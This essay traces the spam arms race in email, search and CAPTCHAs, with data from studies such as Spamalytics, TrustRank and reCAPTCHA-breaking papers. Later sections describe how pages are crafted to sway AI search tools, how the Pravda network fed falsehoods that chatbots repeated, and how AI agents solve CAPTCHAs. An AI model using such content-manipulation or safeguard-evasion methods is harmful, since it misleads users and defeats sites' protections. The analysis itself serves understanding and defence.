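*Proof of Work can Work* (Liu and Camp, 2006) proposed varying the difficulty of the puzzle with the sender's reputation. *The Economics of Proof-of-Work* (Liu, 2007) explained that new senders and known spammers would get hard puzzles and senders with a clean record easy ones. Giving new senders harder puzzles seemed reasonable because, by one security firm's count, over 95% of email from previously unseen network addresses was malicious. John Levine, who writes the blog *Internet and e-mail policy and practice*, objected in 2006 that spammers would adapt, since they had many hijacked computers and could look up which ones had good reputations, as they already did to get round blocklists. Levine also reported that Dwork herself had agreed that hijacked machines made the original scheme unusable.

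Another problem with Liu's proposal is that a mail provider that knows enough about a sender to set the right puzzle difficulty usually knows enough to block or accept the message without requiring a puzzle. The sender's reputation accounts for most of the filtering, and the puzzle adds extra computation that falls partly on honest new senders.

Hashcash ended up with a narrower use than charging every sender. Back was using it to help legitimate mail get past filters, without requiring everyone to attach a stamp. Microsoft's email program, Outlook, had a similar "postmark", which helped receiving servers reduce false positives, according to Microsoft's *How to Enable or Disable Outlook E-Mail Postmark Validation*. Microsoft's *Discontinued features and modified functionality in Outlook 2010* records the postmark's removal. Websites have since begun using the puzzles against programs that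 copy web pages in bulk.

### What a million messages earned

Nobody in these arguments knew how much money spam made. To find out, Kanich, Kreibich and colleagues infiltrated Storm, a large botnet, in *Spamalytics* (2008). Storm's operators sent orders from a few master servers to hijacked computers called proxies, which relayed them to other hijacked computers that sent the spam. The researchers infected eight of their own machines, which became proxies. As orders passed through these machines, they replaced the links in the spam with links to websites they controlled.

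One site copied the online pharmacy that Storm was advertising. Visitors could fill a shopping basket, but clicking "Checkout" produced an error message, so the site never collected card details. The spam would have gone out anyway, and the researchers argued that their changes only made it less harmful. They counted each attempted checkout as a sale, although they couldn't tell whether the visitor would have completed it.

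| Stage | Pharmacy messages or people |
|---|---|
| Messages Storm tried to send | 347,590,389 |
| Accepted by a mail server (estimate) | 82,700,000 |
| Visits to the site | 10,522 |
| Attempts to buy | 28 |

The 28 baskets were worth $2,731.88 in total, or $7.86 per million messages across the 347.6 million sent. A fee of one thousandth of a cent per message, or $10 per million, would have exceeded the entire revenue. The spammer's own share was probably smaller, because pharmacies typically paid commissions of 40% to 50%. With so few sales, chance alone could have moved the result by a third in either direction, and Kanich and colleagues warned against applying it to other campaigns.

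Hiring a third party to send spam cost just under $80 per million messages, about ten times what Storm's pharmacy spam earned, so Kanich and colleagues suspected that Storm's operators were running the pharmacy campaign themselves. They estimated that the campaign could bring in about $3.5 million a year across the whole botnet, before costs.

These figures also help show why computational postage was weak. At Laurie and Clayton's $1 a day per machine, a puzzle lasting only 0.7 seconds would have cost a spammer who bought computers more than $7.86 per million messages. They thought a much longer puzzle, of 43 seconds, was necessary, mostly because they allowed for spam becoming much more lucrative. But Storm's operators already controlled their machines, so a longer puzzle would have reduced the number of messages each machine could send while leaving the cost of using it close to zero.

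Blocking the sending computers had a clearer effect. Of the machines that reported back on their deliveries, 81% appeared at some point on a widely used blocklist, most of them before the researchers saw them receive any instructions. Those listed afterwards were typically added within an hour and a half. Mail servers accepted only about 24% of the pharmacy messages, although they refused some because the addresses didn't exist. Many smaller domains seemed to have no effective defence, which probably helped keep the business going.

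*The Economics of Spam* (Rao and Reiley, 2012) put the annual cost of spam to American firms and consumers at almost $20 billion, and the worldwide revenue of spammers and their merchants at about $200 million. Spam therefore cost others about $100 for every dollar it brought in. If anything, this ratio is too low, because the costs cover one country and the revenue covers the world. Defenders kept paying for filters that never put spammers out of business because even a modest reduction in the harm was worth more than all the revenue from spam.

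Another possible approach was to raise merchants' operating costs, since the margin was so thin. *All the Spammers in the World May Only Make $200 Million a Year* quotes Rao and Reiley's argument that this could make many campaigns unprofitable at the going price of $20 to $50 per million messages.

### Hosting companies and banks

Spammers also depend on other businesses, some of which can refuse to serve them. McColo, a hosting company in San Jose, California, housed the control servers of several of the largest botnets. In November 2008 Brian Krebs, a reporter at the *Washington Post*, took evidence of this to the two companies that connected McColo to the internet, and they cut it off. Worldwide spam fell by between half and three quarters almost overnight. But the computers in the botnets were still infected, and the operators found new hosts or built new botnets. By the following March,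 spam was back to roughly its earlier volume.

In *Click Trajectories* (2011), Kirill Levchenko and colleagues looked for a supplier that would be harder to replace. They followed links in spam for medicines, counterfeit luxury goods and pirated software, and recorded who provided the domain names, web hosting and card payments. They placed more than a hundred orders to identify the banks. Three banks handled the payments for over 95% of the spam-advertised goods in the study. A merchant could replace a blocked domain in minutes, but opening an account with another willing bank took paperwork, money and often weeks.

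*Priceless*, a 2012 paper by Damon McCoy and colleagues, describes what happened when trademark owners acted on this idea. The owners made test purchases, identified the merchants' banks and complained to the card networks, whose rules forbid sales of illegal goods. The banks then closed the merchants' accounts. Merchants moved to other banks and tried to screen out investigators, but persistent complaints made it hard to keep taking cards, and some sellers of pirated software gave up.

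This intervention cost little and didn't require recognising spam messages. Its effect on total spam is hard to separate from that of two other events. SpamIt, one of the largest pharmacy schemes, closed in the autumn of 2010, and Microsoft and US marshals shut down Rustock, a major botnet, in March 2011. Spam volume fell sharply over the same period. Card networks also can't stop a fraudster who steals a password or persuades an accountant to make a bank transfer, so this remedy covers less of the problem as targeted fraud becomes more profitable.

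### Proving which domain sent a message

Email's original design let anyone put any address in the "From" line. Spammers could use a reputable domain's address, so a domain's reputation was of little use to a filter. Three standards, developed from about 2003 onwards, deal with this using the Domain Name System (DNS), the public directory where a domain's owner can publish information for other computers to look up.

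Suppose a bank owns the domain bank.example and writes to a customer:

1. Under SPF (Sender Policy Framework), the bank publishes a list of the servers allowed to send its mail. The customer's mail provider looks up the domain in the return address, which the sending server states before it hands over the message, and checks that the server is on that domain's list.
2. Under DKIM (DomainKeys Identified Mail), the bank's server signs the message with a secret key. The provider fetches the matching public key from DNS and checks the signature. A valid one shows that the holder of the key signed the message and that nobody has altered the signed parts.
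3. Under DMARC (Domain-based Message Authentication, Reporting and Conformance), the provider compares the domain in the visible "From" line with the domains that passed SPF or DKIM. At least one must match. The bank also publishes a policy stating what should happen to messages that fail: nothing, delivery to the spam folder, or rejection.

The third step, DMARC, is necessary because SPF and DKIM don't check the "From" address that the customer sees. A fraudster can send from crook.example, pass SPF and DKIM for that domain, and still write bank.example in the "From" line. DMARC catches this mismatch, but not a fraudster who registers bank-secure.example, publishes all three records and sends authenticated mail from there.

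Spammers were among the early adopters of SPF. Authentication proves which domain is responsible for a message, but a criminal can own that domain.

Authentication still helps, because it lets a provider keep a record for each domain that other people can't easily spoil or exploit. A spammer who can't forge bank.example has to buy a domain with no history, and providers can limit how much mail they accept from it. If a domain costs $10 and lasts for a million messages before providers block it, it adds $10 per million messages to the spammer's costs, which is more than the $7.86 per million that Storm's pharmacy messages earned. Authentication therefore imposes on spammers some of the cost that Dwork and Naor wanted, while an established sender pays little per message. eWeek judged that Penny Black, a Microsoft project for computational postage, lost most of its appeal wherever authentication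 was in place.

### From a law to providers' rules

The United States had meanwhile tried legislation. The CAN-SPAM Act of 2003 allows businesses to send unsolicited advertising as long as they identify themselves truthfully, include a postal address and stop when the recipient asks. It also overrode stricter state laws. The act gave prosecutors and large mail providers a way to pursue some spammers and gave legitimate companies a standard to follow. But spam kept growing after the act took effect in January 2004, and spammers who were already hijacking computers had little reason to comply. Congress had asked the Federal Trade Commission to consider a national do-not-email list. The commission advised against it in 2004 because, without a reliable way to identify senders, spammers could use the list as a directory of working addresses.

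Mail providers could enforce similar rules far more easily because they could refuse the mail. In February 2024 Gmail and Yahoo began to require bulk senders to use SPF, DKIM and DMARC. Google applied this to anyone who sends about 5,000 or more messages a day to personal Gmail accounts. Marketing email must have a one-click unsubscribe option, which the sender must honour within two days (CAN-SPAM allows ten business days). Senders must also keep the share of messages that users report as spam below 0.3%. Microsoft introduced similar authentication rules for its consumer email services in May 2025. It had planned to send failing messages to the junk folder at first, but decided to reject them. Gmail had enforced its own rules gradually, and in November 2025 it began to reject more of the mail that broke them.

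Google reported that Gmail users received 65% fewer unauthenticated messages in 2024, a drop of 265 billion. The drop shows that senders complied, but it is much weaker evidence about spam. Legitimate companies and spammers alike can leave the count by adding the missing DNS records, without changing what they send. The complaint limit is a better guide to whether people want the mail, and senders can't satisfy it by publishing a record. Google has not released figures that separate the effect of the new rules from that of its filters.

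### Which measure did most, and at whose expense

Authentication has probably done the most against email abuse, mainly because it made sender reputation more reliable. It protects against mail forged to look as if it came from banks and employers, which payment interventions barely affect, and its effect has lasted, unlike that of the McColo shutdown. This judgment is partly inferred from how providers work, since no experiment has compared the measures directly. Cutting off card payments was probably more effective, for the effort involved, against spam that sold pills and pirated software. Computational postage never became common enough to have much effect.

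Payment interventions required some test purchases and legal work from trademark owners, and most of the remaining burden fell on merchants selling illegal goods. Authentication burdens a much wider group. In April 2014 Yahoo asked other providers to reject any message with a yahoo.com "From" address that failed DMARC. Spammers had been forging such addresses, but the change also disrupted ordinary mailing lists. When a Yahoo user wrote to a list, the list's server passed the message on from its own address, so SPF no longer matched Yahoo's domain, and adding a footer or subject tag broke the DKIM signature. Other subscribers' providers then bounced the message, and some lists automatically removed those subscribers after repeated bounces. List operators had to rewrite their members' "From" addresses to get mail through.

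Large companies can pay someone to manage all this, but a sports club that runs its own mail server has to set up the same records itself.

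## Search engine spam, 1996 to 2026

A search engine ranks all the pages that match a query, whereas an email provider decides whether to deliver each message. Most people look only at the first few results, so website owners compete for a handful of places, and a poor page does harm just by taking one of them from a better page. Anyone can also see where their page ranks by running a search, while an email spammer has to open an account and send test messages to find out whether a filter blocks a message.

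Spam is also harder to define here. Almost every business wants to rank higher, and much of the work of achieving this, called search engine optimisation (SEO), is harmless. Google (2012) described some of it as constructive, such as using words customers would type instead of industry jargon.

### From words to links

Search engines in the mid-1990s relied heavily on matching the words in a query to the words on a page, so website owners filled their pages with popular search terms, a trick called keyword stuffing. Gyöngyi, Garcia-Molina and Pedersen (2004), in *Combating Web Spam with TrustRank*, give the example of a pornography site that adds thousands of unrelated keywords in a colour that readers can't see. Some engines gave extra weight to words in web addresses, so other spammers created thousands of addresses like "buy-canon-rebel-300d-lens-case".

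Sergey Brin and Larry Page, who built the first version of Google as Stanford students, complained in their 1998 paper *The Anatomy of a Large-Scale Hypertextual Web Search Engine* that junk often crowded out the results people wanted. In November 1997, only one of the four leading commercial search engines returned its own page in the top ten results for a search of its name. Companies were already selling services to manipulate search results.

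Brin and Page's remedy was PageRank, which scores a page by the links that other pages make to it. It imagines a surfer who follows a random link from the current page 85% of the time and otherwise jumps to a random page anywhere on the web. Pages that the surfer visits often get high scores. If pages T₁ to Tₙ link to page A, then

score(A) = 0.15 + 0.85 × [score(T₁)/links(T₁) + … + score(Tₙ)/links(Tₙ)]

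where links(T₁) is the number of links on page T₁. The average page scores about 1. A link from a page with a high score and few other links is worth the most, so a single link from Yahoo's home page could count for more than hundreds from obscure sites.

A page's owner can't directly change other people's links, but can create more pages that link to it. Suppose a shop has no incoming links and scores 0.15. Its owner sets up 100 new pages, each containing only a link to the shop. Each new page also scores 0.15 and passes on 85% of that, or 0.1275. Together they pass on 12.75, which raises the shop's score to 12.9. If the shop then links back to the 100 pages, it raises their scores, which raises its own further until it settles at 46.5, about 310 times its original score, without a link from anyone else.

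| Arrangement | Shop's score |
|---|---|
| No incoming links | 0.15 |
| 100 pages link to the shop | 12.9 |
| The shop also links back to them | 46.5 |
| Two such shops, each with 100 pages, link only to each other | 86 each |

A group of pages like this is called a link farm. In *Link Spam Alliances*, Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina (2005) proved that the third arrangement gives a single page the highest score one spammer can achieve with a fixed number of supporting pages, which is (0.85*k* + 1)/1.85 for *k* supporting pages. Two spammers who cooperate can get higher scores, because their shops stop sending part of their score back to the supporting pages, which nobody needs to find. In Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina's experience, spammers already used all these structures widely, so the two researchers weren't worried about giving them ideas.

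PageRank's inventors anticipated some of this. *The PageRank Citation Ranking* (1998) warned that people can manipulate any ranking based on features they can replicate, and noted that someone could set up many servers that all point at one site. But it called versions of PageRank in which the surfer jumps only to a chosen page "virtually immune to manipulation by commercial interests". People might buy links on important sites, but this seemed "well under control since it costs money". The paper relied on the expense to limit link buying, and it underestimated how much a high ranking would be worth.

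### Spreading trust from vetted sites

Gyöngyi and colleagues tried to make links harder to exploit by starting from sites that a person had checked. They reasoned that good sites rarely link to spam, so a site that a vetted site links to is probably good, though confidence falls with each further link. Their method, TrustRank, uses the same calculation as PageRank, but the surfer's random jumps lead only to vetted sites. Each site divides its trust equally among its links, and some is lost at every step. A link farm gets no trust unless a chain of links connects a vetted site to it.

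The researchers tested TrustRank on 31 million sites indexed by AltaVista, a leading search engine before Google. Gyöngyi examined 1,250 candidates by hand and kept 178, all run by an identifiable organisation such as a university, government body or company. He then classified a separate sample of 1,000 sites, of which 748 were usable, and 135 of those were spam. To compare TrustRank with PageRank, the researchers divided the sites into 20 groups by PageRank score, with 86 sites in the top group and 665 in the second. Almost 20% of the usable sample sites in the second group were spam. When they used TrustRank to order the sites into groups of the same sizes, the top five groups contained virtually no spam.

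This is a strong result from 178 vetted sites, though the same person chose them and judged the test sample. TrustRank could not tell good sites from bad among the more than one third that had no incoming links. It gave them all a score of zero, much as a new mail server starts with no reputation.

Spammers also got links from good sites. Some posted links on message boards. Others built what Gyöngyi and colleagues call a honey pot, a set of useful pages, such as copies of technical manuals, with hidden links to spam, so that the spam benefited when people linked to the manuals. Spammers had also copied the entire Open Directory, a large catalogue of websites, and many of these copies were among the first candidates for vetting.

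Blogs gave spammers an easier way to get links, because anyone could leave a comment containing one. In January 2005 Google's *Preventing comment spam* introduced "nofollow", a label that blogging software could automatically add to every link in a comment. Google would give these links no credit when it ranked pages, so nobody had to decide which comments were spam. Yahoo and Microsoft's MSN Search supported the idea. The label was meant to reduce the value of a successful spam comment, which is *V* in Herley's inequality.

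Comment spam continued despite the nofollow label. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google's Nofollow Link Attribute Didn't Help Improve Blog Comments; Sorry* (2019) reported that even Google's blog had turned off comments. Posting comments with software costs almost nothing, so a few clicks from readers, or a few blogs without the label, may make it worthwhile. Later that year Google (2019) added separate labels for paid links and for links posted by users. It also began to treat nofollow as a "hint" instead of automatically ignoring links that carried it, according to Search Engine Land's *Google to treat nofollow link attribute as a ‘hint’*.

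### Panda, Penguin and the cost of losing a ranking

By 2011, many of the pages that annoyed searchers came from "content farms", which looked for popular searches and produced articles to match them. The Los Angeles Times article *Google changes search formula to push down ‘low-quality’ sites* (2011) named eHow, a site of how-to guides, as an example. Such articles had real sentences on the right topic, so checks for older kinds of spam, such as hidden keywords and link farms, did not catch them.

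Google responded with a change known as Panda. Google's *Finding more high-quality sites in search* (2011) described the targets as sites that copied from others or added little of value. Two months later, Google (2011) extended Panda to English-language searches worldwide and began, in some cases, to use data on which sites people had blocked from their results. In August, it extended Panda to more languages (Google, *High-quality sites algorithm launched in additional languages*, 2011). In April 2012, another change, Penguin, targeted keyword stuffing and link schemes.

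| Change | Searches noticeably affected |
|---|---|
| Panda, United States, February 2011 | 11.8% |
| Panda with data on blocked sites, April 2011 | A further 2% or so of US searches |
| Panda in most other languages, August 2011 | Typically 6–9% |
| Penguin, April 2012 | 3.1% in English, about 3% in German, Chinese and Arabic, 5% in Polish |

These percentages measure the share of searches whose results changed noticeably. They don't measure how much spam disappeared or how many legitimate sites fell in the rankings. The figure for Polish was higher because spam was more common in Polish results.

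One page that Penguin demoted carried links unrelated to its subject, in text that its owner had "spun", or reworded, until it made no sense when read aloud. Spinning was a crude way to turn one article into many that looked different. Language models now do this while keeping the text readable.

Google would not reveal which signals Penguin used because it feared people would game them. But secrecy helps less in search than in email, because website owners can change one thing at a time and see how their ranking changes.

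Penalties raised the cost of search spam. If a search engine stops listing a link farm, its owner has to pay again for domain names, hosting and labor. A long-established shop has more at stake, since it can lose most of its visitors if it falls off the first page of results. But an owner with 50 disposable sites can treat the loss of one as a business expense, just as a spammer does with a blocked account. Penalties therefore tend to deter owners whose sites would be hard to replace.

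### A year of product searches

Independent evidence on how well all this works is scarce. The most useful is *Is Google Getting Worse?* by Bevendorff, Wiegmann and colleagues (2024). They ran 7,392 queries of the form "best headphones" or "best anvils" and collected the top 20 results from each of Bing, DuckDuckGo and Startpage, which passes on Google's results. They did this once in August 2022 and then about every two weeks from October 2022 to September 2023. For comparison, they ran the same queries on ChatNoir, a research engine that ranks 200 million popular pages by their text alone.

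The study focused on affiliate links, which earn a page's owner a commission when a reader clicks or buys. Such links are legitimate, but people can also profit from them by getting a list of products they haven't tested to the top of the results. Affiliate links appeared on 29% of the pages from Startpage, 42% from Bing and 41% from DuckDuckGo, compared with 18% from ChatNoir and about 2% in ChatNoir's whole collection. The 18% is a fairer comparison than the 2%, because a search for "best headphones" ought to return reviews, which often carry affiliate links. On average, higher-ranked pages had more affiliate links and more repetitive wording.

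Google made eleven substantial changes to its ranking during the study. Spam sites often vanished from the results within two weeks of a change, and then affiliate pages slowly became more common again until the next one. Google's results contained somewhat less affiliate spam at the end of the study than at the beginning. Bing started out worse and improved more. But the vocabulary of the pages became steadily less varied on all the search engines, so the drop in the most blatant spam may not have made the results much better to read.

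Search Engine Roundtable pointed out that the study's title led to headlines that overstated its findings. The study covers one kind of search, chosen because the commercial pressure is high, and doesn't measure whether people found what they needed. Its thirteen months of data can't show a long decline, and they end in September 2023, before much of the growth in AI-written pages.

Two of the researchers independently sorted the most common sites into categories such as magazines, "review farms" and spam. They agreed only 76% of the time, and most of the disagreements were over whether a site was a magazine or a review farm, or whether it was a review farm or spam. If two specialists can't agree on what counts as spam, no program can learn a clear boundary from their labels. Magazines were the most common new arrivals among the top sites, which suggested to Bevendorff and colleagues that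 adding a low-quality review section to a respected site had become profitable.

### Rules about purpose and volume

In March 2024 Google introduced three spam policies, set out in its *What web creators should know about our March 2024 core update* (2024). The one most relevant to AI text prohibits "scaled content abuse", which means producing many pages mainly to manipulate rankings, with little benefit to readers. It applies whether software or people write the pages.

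Google therefore doesn't have to determine whether a machine wrote a page. A business can use a chatbot to describe its 40 products without breaking the rule, but a company that pays a hundred people to write worthless articles breaks it. Androutsopoulos and colleagues similarly remarked that an email's wording isn't what makes it spam. Purpose is still hard to prove, but Google can easily see when a site goes from ten articles a month to ten thousand, which gives it reason to look more closely.

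The other two policies cover bought or rented reputation. In expired domain abuse, a spammer buys a lapsed web address to exploit the reputation it built under its former owner. Bevendorff and colleagues had found spam on several domains that the previous owners had probably sold or lost to hijackers. In site reputation abuse, a respected site hosts another company's pages, such as a newspaper's discount-code section, and those pages rank well because of the host's reputation. Both practices exploit the kind of trust TrustRank was designed to measure.

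Wordtracker's *Google is rolling out the March 2024 core and spam updates* (2024) reports that Google expected low-quality, unoriginal content in its results to fall by 40%. After the March 2024 rollout, Google put the reduction at 45%. That figure includes reductions from earlier work, which began in 2022 according to Google's *New ways we’re tackling spammy, low-quality content on Search* (2024), so it doesn't measure the effect of the new policies alone. It depends on Google's own definition of low quality, and outsiders can't repeat the measurement.

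The policy on site reputation has caused the most serious dispute. In November 2024 Google tightened it so that a publisher could no longer escape a penalty by being involved in producing the rented section. A year later the European Commission began investigating whether Google was unfairly demoting news publishers that carry commercial partners' content. The Commission regarded carrying such content as a common and legitimate way for publishers to earn money. Google's *Defending Search users from “Parasite SEO” spam* called the investigation "misguided" and noted that a German court had dismissed a similar claim and found the policy valid and reasonable.

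Without such a rule, anyone could pay a newspaper for a good ranking. But the rule can also demote an accurate, useful page because of who produced it and where it appeared, and the publisher then loses income because of a decision by a company that dominates search. People seldom challenge email spam filters in this way, partly because few defend a sender's right to reach an inbox.

### AI-written pages and AI search answers

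AI now writes a large share of new web pages, but much less of what people find through Google. The SEO firm Graphite sampled 65,000 English-language articles from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and in 2025 estimated that AI had written about half of those published since late 2024. For articles that ranked in Google's results, it estimated 14%. Another SEO company, Ahrefs, found some AI text in 74% of 900,000 new pages in April 2025, but only 2.5% appeared to be entirely AI-written. The two companies' figures differ widely partly because they used different definitions of AI-written, and all the figures depend on the accuracy of AI-text detectors.

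Graphite's 14% doesn't show that Google recognises AI writing. A new page on an unknown site, with no links to it, will usually rank poorly whether a person or an AI wrote it, and mass-produced AI articles tend to appear on such sites. Ranking by reputation could therefore keep most of them out of the results without examining the prose.

AI search tools, which write an answer and cite web pages as sources, may be easier to get into. Allaham and Diakopoulos (2026), in *Synthetic Sources?*, put 712 questions about politics, health and the environment to four of them and collected 26,266 different sources. They could extract the text of 19,154, and the detector Pangram classified about 16% of these as AI-written. The share varied widely:

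| AI search tool | Cited sources classified as AI-written |
|---|---|
| Copilot | 27.8% |
| Gemini | 14.7% |
| Perplexity | 9.4% |
| ChatGPT | 7.3% |

Allaham and Diakopoulos treat their overall figure as a lower bound. When they tried Pangram on 105 articles from sites that journalists had identified as AI-written, it missed about 31%, assuming that AI had written them all. The study didn't check accuracy, and an AI-written source isn't necessarily wrong. The 25 most-cited websites accounted for only 2.9% of the AI-written sources. Most sites outside the top 25, AI-written or not, received only one or two citations.

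A page apparently doesn't need to be on a well-known site for an AI tool to cite it, which makes it easier to influence the tool's answers. Some brands publish AI-written lists of the "best" products in their field and put themselves first. If few other pages cover the subject, an AI tool may have little else to use.

*GEO: Generative Engine Optimization* (Aggarwal et al., 2024) found that adding quotations, statistics and citations to a web page could raise its visibility in AI tools' answers by up to 40%, while keyword stuffing didn't help. Quotations and statistics are normally signs of careful writing, but a language model can add real or made-up ones to any page in seconds.

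Propagandists work on a larger scale. In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, reported that a pro-Russian network called Pravda had published 3.6 million articles in 2024, apparently meant mainly for AI systems. NewsGuard asked ten chatbots about false stories the network had spread, and the chatbots repeated them 33% of the time. NewsGuard chose stories it knew to be false, so the rate for ordinary questions is probably much lower. Still, the network had few human readers, and a conventional search engine would have had little reason to rank its pages highly.

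### Applying the three tests

Search does worse than email on the first test, which is whether harm to users stays low and steady. In product searches, at least, spam rose and fell with each of Google's updates. There are no comparable public figures for other kinds of search, and even less is known about harm to honest websites. A shop that drops from third place to thirtieth often can't tell whether Google mistook it for spam or judged other pages to be better.

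Search also fails the second test, that error rates stay stable for years at steady cost. The gains from eleven substantial ranking changes in about a year mostly faded. Search fails the third test because Google has repeatedly changed what it measures, from words to links and later to users' reactions and the purpose of a whole site.

Once email providers could verify which domain had sent a message, they could judge its owner by a record that was hard to forge. Search engines can already identify the domain a page is on, but they lack this advantage because a spammer can acquire a good record by buying an old domain or renting part of a newspaper's site.

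## CAPTCHAs and proof of being human, 1996 to 2026

A CAPTCHA is a test that websites use to tell people from programs, such as copying out distorted letters or picking the photos that contain a bus. The name stands for "Completely Automated Public Turing test to tell Computers and Humans Apart". The designer of a CAPTCHA starts with a large advantage because they choose the task and can replace it once programs learn to do it, whereas a spam filter has to work with whatever spammers send.

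### A test built on unsolved problems

In *Verification of a human in the loop* (1996), Moni Naor suggested that websites check whether a user is human before handling a request. The user would have to answer a question that people find easy and that the best existing programs often get wrong. Naor and Cynthia Dwork had earlier proposed requiring a computation for each email sent.

According to *Protecting Websites with Reading-Based CAPTCHAs* (Baird and Luk, 2003), the search engine AltaVista began using the first CAPTCHA in 1997. AltaVista let anyone submit a page to its index. Its engineers' patent, *Method for selectively restricting access to computer systems* (2001), describes programs that submitted large numbers of useless or deceptive pages to make a topic more visible. The test asked visitors to read slightly distorted characters. It worked well, though its designers meant it only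 to defeat ordinary text-scanning software.

The theory came from von Ahn, Blum and colleagues (2003), in *CAPTCHA: Using Hard AI Problems for Security*. One of their examples was a 1999 online poll on the best graduate school in computer science. Students at Carnegie Mellon wrote a program to vote for their university, and students at MIT then wrote their own. MIT finished with 21,156 votes and Carnegie Mellon with 21,032, while every other university got fewer than 1,000.

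Under their definition of a CAPTCHA, most people must pass the test with high probability, and anyone who writes a program that passes too often must have solved a problem that AI researchers agree is hard. The designer must also publish how the test works, so that its security doesn't depend on a secret. The reasoning comes from cryptography, where a code is considered safe because breaking it would require solving a mathematical problem that nobody knows how to solve efficiently.

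A designer can also widen a small gap between people and programs by repeating the test. If the best program passes 10% of the time, it passes twice in a row only 1% of the time. But a person who passes 90% of the time passes twice in a row only 81% of the time. A more lenient pass mark over more rounds would fix this, if visitors were willing to complete them.

Von Ahn and colleagues conceded that nobody could prove that a program can't pass a test that people can pass. They also said that most precisely stated and publicised AI problems had eventually been solved. By their reasoning, each CAPTCHA would probably have a limited life, which was better for AI researchers than for websites that needed to keep spammers out.

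### How the puzzles fell

Yahoo used a CAPTCHA called EZ-Gimpy, a single distorted word on a cluttered background, to stop programs from opening email accounts in bulk. *Breaking a Visual CAPTCHA*, by Mori and Malik, reported that their program read 176 of 191 EZ-Gimpy images, or 92%. The program passed 33% of the time on a harder version, which showed ten overlapping words and asked for any three. The paper came out in 2003, but the result was known by late 2002. Manuel Blum, one of the inventors, told SIAM News that he was delighted, according to *Up to the Challenge* (2002). Udi Manber of Yahoo was pleased as an academic, but added that "with my Yahoo hat on, there's more work to be done".

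Mori and Malik pointed out that even a 33% success rate made the harder test useless, because a program can keep trying. It needs about 3,000 attempts to open 1,000 accounts, and each one takes almost no effort. A spam filter that stopped two spam messages in three would still reduce the spam users receive.

Moy and colleagues (2004) raised the success rate on EZ-Gimpy to 99% in *Distortion Estimation Techniques in Solving Visual CAPTCHAs*. Yahoo introduced a new version that August, and for the next decade websites distorted the letters more and more, which also made them harder for people to read. In *Inaccessibility of CAPTCHA*, a note for the web standards body W3C, May (2005) warned that visual tests were a major problem for people who are blind, have low vision or have dyslexia.

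Google, which by then ran reCAPTCHA, the most widely used CAPTCHA service, ended this phase itself. In *Multi-digit Number Recognition from Street View Imagery using Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2013), Google's Goodfellow, Bulatov and colleagues described software they had built to read house numbers in street photographs. A similar model read the hardest category of reCAPTCHA's distorted text with 99.8% accuracy. Like Mori and Malik's method, it came from general research on recognising things in images, so CAPTCHA designers were competing with the whole field of computer vision, where most researchers had no interest in spam.

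Google's *Are you a robot?* (2014) announced that distorted text was "no longer a dependable test". Most visitors would just tick a box while software examined how they behaved before, during and after the click. If the software was unsure about a visitor, it would show them a puzzle, often a grid of photographs.

By 2023 programs could match or beat people on most of the puzzles in common use. Searles, Nakatsuka and colleagues (2023), in *An Empirical Study & Evaluation of Modern CAPTCHAs*, had 1,400 people solve 14,000 CAPTCHAs and compared them with the best published results for programs:

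| Type of CAPTCHA | People: seconds | People: accuracy | Programs: seconds | Programs: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distorted text | 9–15 | 50–84% | under 1 | 99.8% |
| reCAPTCHA photographs | 15–26 | 81% | 17.5 | 85% |
| hCaptcha photographs | 18–32 | 71–81% | 14.9 | 98% |
| Geetest sliding puzzle | 28–30 | not available | 5.3 | 96% |

The comparison is rough because the programs' results come from separate papers, some of which tested earlier versions of the puzzles. For distorted text, the human figure measures how often people agreed with one another, and ignoring capitalization raises it by 20 points on average. Still, when about one person in five fails a test and a program passes it 85% of the time, the test no longer separates people from programs.

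Then Plesner, Vontobel and Wattenhofer (2024), in *Breaking reCAPTCHAv2*, reported solving 100% of the photo puzzles in reCAPTCHA v2, compared with 68% to 71% in earlier work. The 100% means that their program always got through eventually. Its best guess about a picture was right 82.4% of the time, and it often needed several puzzles to get through, about as many as people needed.

reCAPTCHA did stop the program based on evidence about its connection. When all its visits came from one network address, the program got through 20 times, but on the next visit the puzzles kept coming until the researchers gave up after about 200. They also found that visitors' cookies and browsing history strongly influenced how reCAPTCHA treated them. Ten years after Google added behavioural signals to the puzzle, reCAPTCHA seems to have relied mostly on those signals.

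### AI agents in 2025 and 2026

The programs in those studies were specialized. AI agents, which are general models that operate a web browser, had more trouble at first. *CaptchaMind* (2026) cites a 2025 benchmark on which the best agents solved about 40% of the puzzles, far fewer than people did. The paper's own model, trained specifically on CAPTCHAs, solved 71% of real-world examples.

General agents have improved quickly but unevenly. *HLL* (2026) tested them on ten kinds of interactive CAPTCHA. Claude Opus 4.6 did best, making a few errors on tasks such as clicking icons in a given order. On pages with added distractions, GPT-5.4 solved every puzzle in five of the ten categories but only 22% of the icon puzzles, for an average of 70%. Both models have since been superseded. In October 2026, *CaptchaAgent* (Sun, Chen and colleagues) reported that agents still had difficulty with exact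 counting, geometry and steps in a fixed order.

Two reports from September 2026 show that AIs perform unevenly on CAPTCHAs. 심 (2026), in *AI도 '인간 인증' 통과*, reported for the Korean agency Yonhap that an AI had finished a 48-stage puzzle game based on CAPTCHAs. Schneier (2026), in *Are AIs Still Struggling with CAPTCHAs?*, discussed a transcript from Anthropic in which one of its most capable models, which isn't generally available, had to pick the shape that didn't match the others. The model went over the same images repeatedly until the test expired.

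There are still puzzles that defeat some very good models. A website could use them for a while, but it would have to keep finding new ones that ordinary people can do in a few seconds. Searles and colleagues found that people already fail the existing ones fairly often. Puzzles fail two of the three tests for a settled contest, because their error rates did not hold and providers kept changing what they measured. They don't do well on harm to users either. In a follow-up study by Searles and colleagues, 30% of participants dropped out before finishing, even though they were being paid.

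### A tenth of a cent per visitor

Paying someone to solve a CAPTCHA was always a simpler way past it. Motoyama, Levchenko and colleagues (2010), in *Re: CAPTCHAs*, bought solutions from eight services over about five months and also signed up as workers. A customer's software sent in an image, a worker typed the answer, and the service returned it in a median of 14 seconds. For most services, 86% to 89% of the answers were correct.

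CAPTCHA-solving services charged between $1 and $20 per thousand CAPTCHAs. Workers' pay had fallen from as much as $10 per thousand in 2007 to about 75 cents in 2010, as the work moved from Eastern Europe to China, India, Bangladesh and Vietnam. At one service, the hundred best-paid workers averaged $106 a month in December 2009 and $47 after the bonus system changed. The cheapest service could solve at least 27 CAPTCHAs a second, or more than two million a day.

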